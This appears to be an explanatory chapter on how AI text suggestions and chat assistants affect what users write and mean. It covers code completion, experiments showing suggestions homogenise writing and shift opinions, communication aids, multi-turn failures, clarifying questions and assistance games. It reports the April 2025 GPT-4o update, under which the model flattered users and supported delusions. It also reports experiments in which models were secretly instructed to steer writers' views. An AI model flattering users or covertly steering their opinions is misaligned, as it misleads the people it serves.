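The assistant with the highest acceptance rate had the lowest success rate of the three. Ellis and colleagues suspect that a programmer accepts short suggestions more readily, whether or not they help. They propose a different score, which is zero if the program fails its tests and otherwise

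0.999^(0.1 × tokens read + 0.5 × tokens written)

A correct program that required reading 500 suggested tokens and writing 200 would score 0.999^150, or about 0.86. This score counts both correctness and effort, but its weights are the researchers' own estimates, and computing it requires a test of what the programmer wanted. Empower also did best on this score. Depending on the models, it solved between 31% and 191% more problems than an assistant trained to write the next 20 tokens.

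Ellis and colleagues then tested Empower with 18 people. Each person worked on one of two short Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes, then for 15 minutes each with Empower and the original model, in random order. The original model was limited to 20 tokens.

| Result | Empower | Original model, at most 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
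| Acceptance rate | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

In this study, 78% of participants said they would enjoy using Empower more than the other assistant. They also tended to find its suggestions more relevant, but this difference was not statistically significant. Participants deleted less text after accepting Empower's suggestions, but this may be partly because the suggestions were shorter. If accepted suggestions were about as long as the average one shown, participants deleted a larger share of the text they accepted from Empower (22%) than from the other assistant (16%). They also accepted fewer suggestions from Empower, about 17 each compared with 21.

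The study used a much looser threshold than the main simulations because people in a pilot preferred it. At η = 4, a stretch needs a combined probability of only about 0.06, so it can include three choices between equally likely options. In Sam's example, it could continue past the choice between logins and orders. The participants' preference is therefore better evidence for shorter, less frequent suggestions than for stopping at every important decision.

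Ellis and colleagues do not report whether participants solved the problems or finished sooner with Empower. Participants had already spent 25 minutes on the same problem before they tried the assistants, so they probably knew what they wanted to write. The training programs were competition solutions written by another language model. Ordinary software follows conventions that differ from project to project, and Ellis and colleagues note that it may require a better way of estimating what a programmer will write next.

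## How suggestions change what people write

Acceptance rates and click rates count a suggestion as successful when the user takes it, whether the user recognised what they already meant to write or changed their mind on seeing it. A cartoon in Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024), *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, shows someone about to name the Indian film star Shah Rukh Khan as their favourite celebrity when the system suggests Sylvester Stallone. The person decides that Stallone is great too and accepts, which the system would record as a correct prediction.

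Suppose an email program suggests "Sounds great!" to 100 people invited to an office party, and 35 of them send it, including 20 who would have written it anyway. The other 15 might have asked when the party ends, or said they would try to come. All 35 pressed the same button, so the records don't show which of them would have written it anyway. A randomly chosen comparison group that sees no suggestions would show roughly how many people the suggestion swayed, but not which ones.

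A suggestion can change a message in at least three ways. Suppose Priya finds the new rota fair but confusing. When her manager asks about it, her keyboard suggests "really good".

- Saving effort: she still finds the rota confusing, but "really good" is near enough and explaining the problem would take more typing.
- Anchoring: the words appear before she has settled on her own. She writes the rest of the message about what is good, and the confusion never comes up.
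- Change of opinion: after sending the message, she thinks better of the rota than she did before.

Asking Priya what she had wanted to say might reveal the first. Anchoring is harder to detect because she may not remember an alternative. To detect a change of opinion, researchers have to ask her about the rota later, with no suggestion on the screen, and compare her answer with those of people who wrote unaided.

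### Shorter and more predictable captions

*Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) reports an experiment on single-word suggestions in which 109 people captioned 12 photographs on their own phones. Each person wrote four captions with three suggestions always visible, four with none, and four with suggestions shown only when the model was confident enough. The researchers varied the order of these conditions between participants.

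They called a word predictable if it would have been one of the keyboard's three suggestions before the writer typed its first letter. They applied this test to every caption, including those written without suggestions. The table shows the estimated average number of words per caption.

| Suggestions shown | Predictable words | Unpredictable words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 7.93 | 6.69 | 14.62 |
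| Only when confident | 7.53 | 5.83 | 13.36 |
| Always | 8.31 | 5.55 | 13.86 |

Captions contained 1.14 fewer unpredictable words when suggestions were always visible (95% confidence interval 0.68 to 1.60). The increase in predictable words was smaller and could be due to chance. Hiding the less confident suggestions did not bring the number of unpredictable words back up.

Arnold and colleagues propose two explanations. A writer may replace a specific word with a more general suggestion, such as "hitter" with "man", or may skip a word. For example, someone about to type "green tennis court" sees "tennis" in the suggestion bar, taps it and leaves out "green". The language model had no access to the photographs, so it had no information about the court's color. Of the captions written without suggestions, 69% had at least one place where the keyboard would have offered the word after the next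 one. In an analysis planned only after seeing the data, the researchers found about 0.3 fewer adjectives per caption when suggestions were always visible.

Saving effort doesn't fully explain these results. If participants had only wanted to do less work, their captions should have been shortest without suggestions, when they had to type every letter, but those captions were the longest. The same people accepted shorter captions once the keyboard offered a way to write them, which fits anchoring better.

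The effect may be smaller on ordinary keyboards. The keyboard in this study had no autocorrect, and its model was trained on image captions, so its predictions suited the task unusually well. The 48 participants who ignored the suggestions in a practice round were also encouraged to try again. Arnold and colleagues do not claim that commercial keyboards change writing to the same degree, but they warn that even a small bias could compound if developers train later models on text written with suggestions. In the party example, a model trained on the sent messages would give "Sounds great!" a probability of 35%, although only 20% of people would have written it unprompted.

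### The tone of a conversation

Suggesting whole replies can change the tone of a conversation. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues, 2023), 291 pairs discussed a policy issue in a messaging app. The researchers randomly gave each pair Google's reply suggestions, positive suggestions, negative suggestions or none, then scored each conversation's emotional tone with a program that uses word lists and rules.

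Conversations with negative suggestions were more negative than those with positive suggestions (d = 0.35, where d is the difference in standard deviations) or with Google's Smart Reply suggestions (d = 0.32). People were randomly assigned to the suggestions they saw, so a difference in mood between the groups is unlikely to explain these results. Google's suggestions did not make conversations significantly more positive than no suggestions, so Smart Reply's positive bias doesn't necessarily change a whole conversation much.

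When Hohenstein and colleagues removed the suggested replies from the transcripts, the differences in tone nearly disappeared. The suggestions seem to have changed the tone because people sent them, and had little effect on the messages people typed themselves. This is consistent with people saving effort by sending a reply that was close enough to what they meant. The experiment didn't measure whether the senders felt as positive or negative as their replies sounded.

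In an earlier experiment with 219 pairs, the same team randomly decided whether each participant had access to suggested replies, and used this to estimate the effect of sending them. When one person sent more suggested replies, the other typed more positive messages (p = 0.031) and rated the sender as more cooperative. But people who believed their partner was using suggestions rated that partner as less cooperative, and these beliefs correlated only weakly with actual use (r = 0.22). The evidence that a positive tone spreads to typed messages is weak, since typed messages hardly differed between conditions in the second experiment.

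### Opinions in the text and afterwards

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) tested whether suggestions could change opinions. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the US to write a post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others got suggestions from GPT-3, a large language model, which they had secretly instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. Independent judges labelled the opinion in each sentence of the posts.

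Participants with the favourable model were about twice as likely as the unaided group to argue that social media is good, and those with the critical model were about twice as likely to argue that it is bad. Because the shifts were in opposite directions, using an assistant cannot by itself explain them.

On a scale from −1 (bad for society) to 1 (good), each model moved the average opinion in the posts by about 0.29. Saving effort explains part of this shift, which was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. Participants chose how long to spend, so slow and fast writers may have differed in other ways. Participants still wrote 63% of their sentences without any suggested text, and took only 11.5% entirely from the model.

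A survey after the writing task is better evidence of a change of opinion than the posts, because people no longer saved typing by agreeing with the model. In the survey, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the unaided group. Both models had small effects on the survey answers (d = 0.22 and 0.19), less than half the size of their effects on the posts.

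Jakesch and colleagues think it unlikely that participants gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted, since only about 14% mentioned a possible effect on opinions when asked about the study's purpose. If new arguments had persuaded people, the posts should have moved gradually towards the model's view, but the shift was already present in the first sentence.

In a larger study, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) ran two experiments with 2,582 people. Opinions in both the writing and a later survey again moved towards the model's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting by felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased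 suggestions changed opinions more than reading prepared arguments did, and that warnings before or after the task did not prevent the change. Four of the study's six authors had worked on the social media experiment, so this is not an independent replication.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation for such changes. Suggestions drew participants' attention when they were looking for ideas, and their next thoughts followed the framing on the screen. Participants also reworked the suggested text in their tone and supported it with their experiences, which made the model's framing part of their own reasoning. The paper describes its evidence as not strictly causal.

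The social media experiment used a model that favored one side unusually strongly. Of the full sentences it suggested, 86% supported the assigned side, and hidden instructions, which an ordinary keyboard doesn't have, kept steering it back when a participant argued the opposite. Participants took the survey soon after writing, so the results don't show whether their new opinions lasted.

These results make it less reliable to ask users afterwards whether a message was what they meant, which is one of the better ways to check intent. In the social media study, only 10% of participants who already agreed with the model noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. A user whose view has moved towards a suggestion can honestly say that it matched what they meant. The absence of complaints is therefore weak evidence that suggestions preserved users' meaning,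 although a complaint is still good evidence of a failure.

### Indian writers and American style

A model can also influence writing without being told to take a side. Agarwal and colleagues recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the US to write four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o. The first food it suggested to Indian participants was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

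Acceptance rates can overstate how well a system suits its users. Indian writers accepted 25% of suggestions in an average task, compared with 19% for Americans, and suggested text made up 53% of their writing, compared with 42%. But the first celebrity the model suggested was never the one an Indian participant finally wrote about. The paper also reports that Indians edited suggestions in more of their tasks, 63.5% compared with 59.4%. However, its test treats 100 random resamples of the same data as separate observations, and a gap this small among 260 tasks could easily be due to chance.

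Suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. The average similarity between Indian and American texts on the same topic rose from 0.48 to 0.54, where 1 means identical. To see which group's style changed more, the researchers compared each group's assisted writing with the other group's unaided writing. Indian writing moved towards the American style (d = 0.22) more than American writing moved towards the Indian one (d = 0.12).

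The researchers also trained a program to tell which country a writer came from. For the emails, its accuracy fell from 82.9% without suggestions to 60% with them. Always guessing the larger group would have been right about 55% of the time, so the program could detect little difference in style when writers had suggestions. The sample included only 118 emails.

The emails are evidence that suggestions did more than replace Indian foods and festivals with Western ones, because such replacements should have had little effect on a request for leave. Better grammar is also unlikely to explain the whole effect. A grammar checker found fewer errors with suggestions in both groups, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the Americans.

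Participants' descriptions changed more clearly than their choice of subject. None of the 24 unaided Indian participants chose sushi, while three of the 36 with suggestions did, and Christmas was about equally common in both groups. But an unaided essay on Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps, while one written with suggestions called the festival a time for "family gatherings and joyous celebrations", which is also true of many other festivals. It is unknown whether this writer had wanted to include the religious details, because nobody recorded in advance what participants intended to write.

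Longer suggestions may lead writers to contribute less of their own content. In a test with 126 people, Zindulka and colleagues found that replies were more varied when people answered individual sentences of an email, with optional suggestions, than when they started from a complete generated draft. They also describe an earlier study in which whole-email suggestions made people faster but had them editing rather than writing, while sentence suggestions gave them a greater sense of control and led to more original content.

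### Communication aids

People who use communication aids, or augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), have the strongest reasons to accept a phrase that is only close to what they mean. Some select letters with their eyes, and others use a single switch that they may have to press several times per choice. At 2 words per minute, retyping a five-word sentence takes two and a half minutes, and the conversation may have moved on by then. Frisch and colleagues expect that users may accept more long predictions as they tire, so a rising acceptance rate could reflect fatigue rather than better predictions.

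Researchers often measure the accuracy of typed text by its word error rate:

word error rate = (words substituted + words deleted + words inserted) / words in the intended text

This rate measures how closely the output matches the intended wording. The first two examples in the table are invented, and the third comes from a study of an eye-typing system.

| Intended text | Output | Word error rate | Result |
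|---|---|---|---|
| I can't come on Thursday | Thursday isn't possible for me | 100% | Same answer |
| I can't come on Thursday | I can come on Thursday | 20% | Opposite answer |
| I saw him play in the bedroom | I saw him play in the backyard | 14% | Wrong place |

The harmless paraphrase gets the worst possible score for a text of its length, and the most damaging error gets a fairly good one. Like "Your guide is here" in the autocorrect example, "I can come on Thursday" contains no sign of a mistake.

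Frisch and colleagues propose comparing embeddings and having language models judge whether an output preserves the intent. Such measures would recognise the paraphrase, but they need testing on small changes that reverse a meaning. In the comparison of decoding methods described earlier, an embedding measure seemed to miss fine differences between similar answers. A rough match may be enough when chatting with a friend, while someone describing symptoms to a doctor may need precise words. Frisch and colleagues would therefore use automatic scores only alongside their proposed checks with users. They also recommend asking people to write text they expect the system to handle badly, since names and unusual words may disappear from messages if users learn to avoid them.

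*Using large language models to accelerate communication for eye gaze typing users* (Cai, Venugopalan and colleagues, 2024) introduces SpeakFaster, the system behind the "backyard" example. The user types only the first letter of each word, such as "ishpitb", and a language model uses these letters and the conversation so far to propose five phrases. If none is right, the user can spell out part of a word to get new phrases. If a phrase has one wrong word, the user can select that word and choose an alternative with the same first letter, such as "bedroom" instead of "backyard".

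Two people with ALS, a disease that gradually removes control of movement, entered text 29% to 60% faster with SpeakFaster than with their usual kind of predictions. In simulations, SpeakFaster saved up to 65.7% of key presses and other selections, compared with 48.2% for a conventional predictive keyboard. It could find about two-thirds of the phrases from just the initials of their words when it had the earlier conversation, but only about half as many without it.

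The simulated user in these tests kept correcting until the exact phrase appeared. A real user might accept a phrase that is close but not exact, which would save even more selections and make the system look better. The initials are some evidence of what the user means, as taps are for autocorrect, but "I can't come on Thursday" and "I can come on Thursday" have the same initials. The user has to notice the difference before pressing the button that speaks the phrase aloud.

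AAC users want both speed and control over what they say, and these can conflict. Frisch and colleagues cite research by Judge and Townend in which users wanted to speak quickly and spontaneously and connected speed with dignity in conversation. Other work they review found that AAC users want to keep control over how they communicate. Frisch and colleagues argue that a high typing speed can hide a loss of the user's own voice. Long predictions can also lead listeners to think that the AI is deciding what to say. A user may reasonably accept these drawbacks to join the conversation in time, and may choose differently when telling a joke than at a medical appointment.

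### When the writer prefers the suggestion

A suggestion that changes what someone writes can still help them say what they mean. People often find out what they want to say while writing, and a suggestion may supply a better word than the one they had in mind. If Priya is struggling to describe the rota and recognises "fair but hard to follow" as exactly right, the system has helped her express her meaning, even though she would never have thought of the phrase herself.

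Some of the results favor suggestions. When Arnold and colleagues asked which keyboard had been most helpful for accuracy, specificity and speed, participants chose the one with constant suggestions 206 times and the one without suggestions 20 times. They also reported less mental effort with suggestions. Of the captions written with constant suggestions, 24 contained a typing or spelling error, compared with 73 of those written without suggestions. In the messaging experiment, people gave better ratings to partners who used more suggested replies. In the cross-cultural study, Indian participants finished each text about 35% faster with suggestions.

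A shorter text may also communicate just as well. "A man swinging a bat" is enough to identify a photograph if the others show trains and kites, and a missing adjective matters only if there are two batters. Arnold and colleagues measured the words in the captions but did not ask readers to match captions to pictures, so their results can't show whether readers lost useful information.

Writers' preference for the assisted text is a less convincing defence of suggestions when the suggestions have changed their opinions. People may be glad to have a new view and still object to how they came to hold it, particularly if they never noticed that the system favoured one side. A stronger test would be to record people's opinions and intended message before they see any suggestions, and then ask them days later to choose between assisted and unassisted versions of their text.

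## Chat assistants trained to give the best next reply

Companies usually train chat assistants with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards each reply separately according to people's preferences, and they rarely wait days to find out whether a user still likes a text. An assistant trained this way can be greedy over turns even if it samples its tokens at random or searches widely for the best wording.

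### A guess or a question

Suppose Priya tells an assistant, "Write to my manager about Thursday." Given her request and the email thread, there is a 0.6 chance that she wants to decline the shift and a 0.4 chance that she wants to swap it for another day (all numbers are invented). A message that fits her meaning is worth 10 to her, and one that doesn't is worth 2. If the assistant first asks which she wants and then writes the right message, the result is worth 9, because the effort of answering takes away 1.

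Guessing that Priya wants to decline is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 2 = 6.8 on average, so asking is better by 2.2. But the benefit of asking comes one turn later. A rater who sees only the next reply has to compare a finished message with a question that has taken some of Priya's time and produced nothing so far. The rater may well prefer the message, and training on such ratings teaches the assistant to guess.

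This is an objective mismatch. Each rating can be a fair judgement of a single reply, so rating single replies more carefully wouldn't solve the problem.

The comparison also depends on how easily Priya can correct a wrong guess. If she could type "no, I want to swap" and immediately get the right message, a wrong guess might be worth 8 instead of 2. Guessing would then average 9.2, slightly more than asking. With these numbers, guessing first is better whenever a wrong guess, including its correction, is worth more than 7.5. The case for asking is stronger if assistants recover badly from wrong guesses.

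### Recovering from a wrong start

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, took 600 instructions from existing benchmarks and cut each into pieces. In one problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he needs 60. In the cut-up version, a simulated user starts by asking how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then reveals at most one more fact per turn. An assistant that answers before it learns about the melting will get 3 hours instead of the correct 5.

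Across 15 models and six kinds of task, models performed 39% worse on average when they received an instruction in pieces over several turns than when they received it all at once. When they got all the pieces in a single message, they kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording was not the main cause. In a smaller test with two models, spreading an instruction over just two turns made results much less reliable.

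Models often answered too early. On the programming and mathematics tasks, scores averaged 30.9 out of 100 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth. All 15 models showed this difference, but it is only a correlation, and models may be more likely to wait on problems they would have solved anyway.

Another test gives better evidence that early answers do lasting harm. After the usual conversation, the simulated user repeated every fact in one final message, and the model tried again. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

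| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| Pieces over several turns | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| Pieces over several turns, then all repeated | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the final message contains the same facts as the single message in the second row. The main difference is that the model's input also includes the earlier conversation, with its own wrong answers. GPT-4o still scored about 14 points lower. Laban and colleagues also found that correct programs were 27% longer when they came from a multi-turn conversation. The researchers think models build on their previous attempts and fail to discard their earlier assumptions.

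The main experiment used a temperature of 1, so the models were not decoding greedily. Lowering GPT-4o's temperature to 0 made its answers to complete instructions much more consistent, reducing the gap between its good and bad runs from 17.8 points to 2.8. It did little to help when the instruction came in pieces. GPT-4o's gap fell only from 41.0 points to 31.8, and GPT-4o-mini's didn't fall at all. Laban and colleagues explain that a difference of one token in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation.

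Answering immediately did not hurt translation. When the simulated user revealed a German document two sentences at a time, the two models tested translated it about as well as when they had the whole text. Later sentences rarely change how to translate earlier ones, unlike the detail that the snowballs melt, which changes the entire answer.

The users were simulated, so it is hard to tell how large the problem is in practice. Laban and colleagues believe real conversations go worse, because real users may misunderstand the assistant, give up or never provide all the information. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated users were too passive and did not correct the model's wrong assumptions. It attributes the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models infer, and reports recovering much of the lost performance by rewriting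 the user's input before the model answers.

Both points could be right. A real user who saw "3 hours" might reply, "But some of them melt," but one who didn't notice the error would be left with the wrong answer. The 15 models also date from 2025 or earlier, so the drop may be smaller for current ones. Laban and colleagues recommend that users whose conversation has gone wrong start a new one with all the requirements in a single message.

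### How often models ask

Models could avoid some wrong starts by asking a question first, but available tests suggest they seldom do. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) gives the example of someone who enters a room full of jackets and asks, "What size is that jacket?" A human listener would ask which jacket the speaker meant. The paper reports that earlier studies found language models tend to choose a jacket and answer.

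Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, compared how often models recognise an ambiguous question with how often they ask about it. They gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 were ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. Most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when told to judge whether each question was ambiguous. When they were told to answer the questions instead, even the models that asked for clarification most often did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous ones. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages made the answers more accurate and clarifying questions even rarer.

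Su and Cardie conclude that models can detect ambiguity but that training rewards them for answering anyway. This fits the argument about single-reply ratings, but the experiment did not vary the training, so it can't confirm the cause. It may also exaggerate the gap between the models' ability to detect ambiguity and how they respond to it. Most models also labelled many clear questions as ambiguous, so part of their apparent skill came from overusing that label. The instruction to answer may have discouraged clarifying questions. A reply that named the actress in each film would presumably have counted as a direct answer, although it could be more useful than a question.

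Su and Cardie published these results in May 2026 but tested older models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5. The low rates may not apply to the assistants people use now.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Ratings of single replies can also favour agreement over good advice. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update within days because the model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that the model had even supported users' delusions.

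OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also said that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

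Adding a new signal can change which reply scores highest. In an invented example, Priya is furious about the rota and asks whether she should resign tonight. A reply that advises her to sleep on it scores 8 on the main signal and 4 on predicted thumbs-up, while one that praises her courage scores 6 and 9. If thumbs-up has weight w and the main signal has weight 1 − w, the cautious reply scores 8 − 4w in total and the flattering one scores 6 + 3w. Training therefore favours the flattering reply once w exceeds about 0.29.

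OpenAI's tests before release did not prevent this. Its offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. It later described that decision as "the wrong call". The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model's behaviour was unacceptable, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

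OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It planned to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

The case shows that approval from raters and test users can be misleading, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI has not published a comparison with each change removed. Fortune (2025) reported a hacker's claim to have extracted the model's hidden instructions before and after the withdrawal, and the differences he described could also have contributed. The training went against OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour, which already had a section against sycophancy, as Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed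 out in the same report.

### Rewarding the rest of the conversation

One remedy is to score a reply by how the whole conversation turns out. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, define a multi-turn reward for a reply m to a user with goal g:

MR(m) = E[R*(conversation so far + m + future turns | g)]

E is the average over the ways the conversation might continue. R* scores the whole conversation by adding a measure of task success to a language model's rating of the interaction, then subtracting a penalty for the amount of text the user has to read and write. In Priya's case, this kind of reward would give the guess 6.8 and the question 9, whereas the next-turn rating may score the guess higher.

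Calculating this average requires turns that haven't happened yet, so Wu and colleagues had a second language model simulate the user. They gave it the user's goal, and it continued the conversation for a few turns after each candidate reply. They used the resulting rewards to train a small model, Llama-3.1-8B.

One example of the effect is a request for a program that splits a text file into words. One reply provided code that also converted everything to lower case and removed common words, which the user hadn't asked for. Another reply first asked about the user's preferences. A language model rated the first reply as more helpful. Both replies scored zero for task success, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question scored much higher on the multi-turn reward when the simulation looked two or three turns ahead.

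The table shows results with simulated users. The middle column is the original model with instructions to ask questions.

| Task and measure | Original model | Told to ask | Multi-turn training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents (BLEU) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| Programs (tests passed) | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics (correct answers) | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The trained model did best on all three tasks, though it still failed most of the programming and mathematics problems. On the document task, Wu and colleagues also trained a version whose reward had the same components but used no simulated future turns. It did worse than the versions trained with simulated turns, which suggests that the simulation itself helped.

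They then had 201 people write a blog post, story or personal statement with one of the three assistants. Participants who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied than those who used the original, and spent 10.4% less time. They rated the quality of their documents 8.5 out of 10 on average. Participants took longer with the model that had only been told to ask questions than with the original, and one complained that it "asked me the same questions over and over".

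These results suggest that training a model to ask questions works better than instructing it to. But every participant had to take at least eight turns, which may have favoured a model trained for long conversations. High ratings also don't show that the documents expressed what people originally meant, since suggestions can change what writers want to say.

### When a question is not worth asking

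Every question takes the user's time, and many requests have one obvious reading. Let p be the probability of the likeliest reading, R the value of a right guess, W the value of a wrong one and c the cost of a question. If the answer settles the matter, asking is better when

(1 − p)(R − W) > c

In Priya's request, R is 10, W is 2 and c is 1, so the assistant should ask only if p is below 0.875. If her earlier messages made it 95% likely that she wanted to decline, a guess would be worth 9.6 on average and a question would be worth 9. The rule also implies that a question is pointless if every answer would lead to the same reply, because R − W would be zero. *When to Ask, When to Answer* likewise recommends asking only when the answer meaningfully changes the decision, and it trains a small separate program to decide when a language model should ask.

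Training a model to ask more questions can make it ask too many. Wu and colleagues tested their model, without further training, on questions about short texts. Human annotators had labelled each question as ambiguous or clear.

| Model | Asked about ambiguous questions | Answered clear questions directly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.4% | 95.6% |
| Original Llama-3.1-8B | 16.3% | 90.4% |
| Multi-turn training | 52.8% | 72.3% |

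The trained model asked about more than half of the ambiguous questions, but also about more than a quarter of the clear ones. It does the right thing more often than the original model only if more than about a third of all questions are ambiguous. But the two mistakes may not be equally serious. In Priya's example, guessing when the assistant should have asked loses 2.2 points, while a needless question loses 1. With those penalties, the trained model scores better than the original once about 18% of questions are ambiguous.

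An assistant can also deal with ambiguity without asking. It could write one message that declines the shift and another that proposes a swap, and Priya would only have to read both. It could also write the likelier one and state its assumption at the top, which makes a wrong guess easier to notice and fix. If she hasn't decided what she wants, a draft may even work better than a question, since people in Yao and colleagues' study worked out what they wanted by reacting to drafts. With any of these options, the assistant still has to estimate how likely each reading is.

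### Assistance games

Assistance games build this uncertainty into the assistant's objective. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game between a human and a robot, which here could be a user and a chat assistant. It consists of:

- a set of states s, such as the conversation and the current draft
- a set of actions for each player, a^H for the human and a^R for the robot
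- a rule T(s′ | s, a^H, a^R) that gives the probability of each next state
- a parameter θ that describes what the human wants, which only the human knows
- a reward R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), which both players receive
- a probability distribution over the starting state and θ, which both players know
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which determines how much later rewards count

Both players try to maximise the same total:

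E[Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ^H, aₜ^R; θ)]

The robot's payoff is the human's actual reward, which the robot can't observe directly. It therefore has a reason to find out what the human wants, even without a separate reward for asking questions, and the human has a reason to teach it. The payoff is summed over all turns, so if a question lowers the reward by 1 now and makes a later reply worth 10, both effects count.

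The robot treats what the human does as evidence about θ and updates its estimate by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | action) ∝ P(action | θ) × P(θ)

This has the same form as autocorrect's noisy-channel rule, with the user's goal in place of the intended word and the user's actions in place of the taps. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of strategies depends only on the current state and the robot's current beliefs about θ. This makes the problem much easier than cooperation with hidden information in general, though the solution can still be very hard to compute.

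One example shows why a person might act differently when an assistant is watching. A human can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. A robot then makes 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips. If the human does this with the robot watching, the robot might infer a strong preference and make 90 more, for a total value of 47.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot infers that both are about equally useful, it makes 50 of each and the total is 51. The human gives up 0.04 at first but gains about 3.2 overall.

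This works only if the robot interprets the mixed pair as the human intended. The best pair of strategies depends on the human and robot being able to coordinate perfectly in advance, but Priya and her assistant have never agreed on what a vague request means.

### Building houses with an uncertain assistant

For years, researchers had tested assistance games only on very small problems. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) tried a larger one based on the building game Minecraft. An assistant helps a person build a house whose plan only the person can see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans. Correctly placing or removing a block earns one point, and doing so incorrectly loses one.

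A standard reinforcement learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues then trained a network to predict the plan and the person's next action, and used these predictions to search through possible future moves. After training, the resulting assistant worked just as well with the search switched off.

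They compared it with two assistants that learned by imitation. One predicted the builder's next action and acted only when confident, much like code completion. The other was trained further on recordings of an expert helper. The table shows results with a simulated builder, which finished about 90% of the house in every case.

| Assistant | Share of house built by assistant | Builder's actions |
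|---|---|---|
| None | | 245 |
| Predicts the builder | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates an expert helper | 2.9% | 241 |
| Assistance game | 26.0% | 179 |

Sixteen people then built houses with different helpers. They rated the assistance-game version 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness. The helper that imitated an expert scored 1.7, and a human expert scored 4.0. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with the assistance-game version than when they built alone. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. In one case, after it built the walls too high, a participant removed one block and it removed the others at that height.

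The comparison has limits. The expert recordings came from half of just 18 building sessions, so more data might have improved the imitation-trained assistant. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test a version trained with RLHF, the method most relevant to chat assistants. Finally, a wrong block is easy to recognise by checking the plan, but there is no such plan for a message to Priya's manager.

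### Errors in the model of the user

To learn from what a user does, an assistant needs P(action | θ), a model of how people with different goals behave. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight such models as simulated builders. The models trained only to earn points were far too efficient. One finished 96% of a house in five minutes, while real people finished 42%. A model that imitated recorded players finished only 17%. One that combined imitation with planning finished 44%, and the researchers used it to train their final assistant. When they tested each assistant with all eight builders, those trained with the overly efficient builders did worst.

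Laidlaw and colleagues also outline how assistance games could work for chat. One language model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. For programming, hidden tests could define the task. If Sam's tests included a customer who logs in but never orders, the assistant would have a reason to check what "inactive" meant, even if Sam didn't notice the mistake. Unlike Empower, which leaves hard-to-predict choices to the programmer, this assistant would try to infer the goal. They have not tested the proposal, which would depend on the simulated user behaving like a real one. Critics found the same weakness in Laban and colleagues' experiment.

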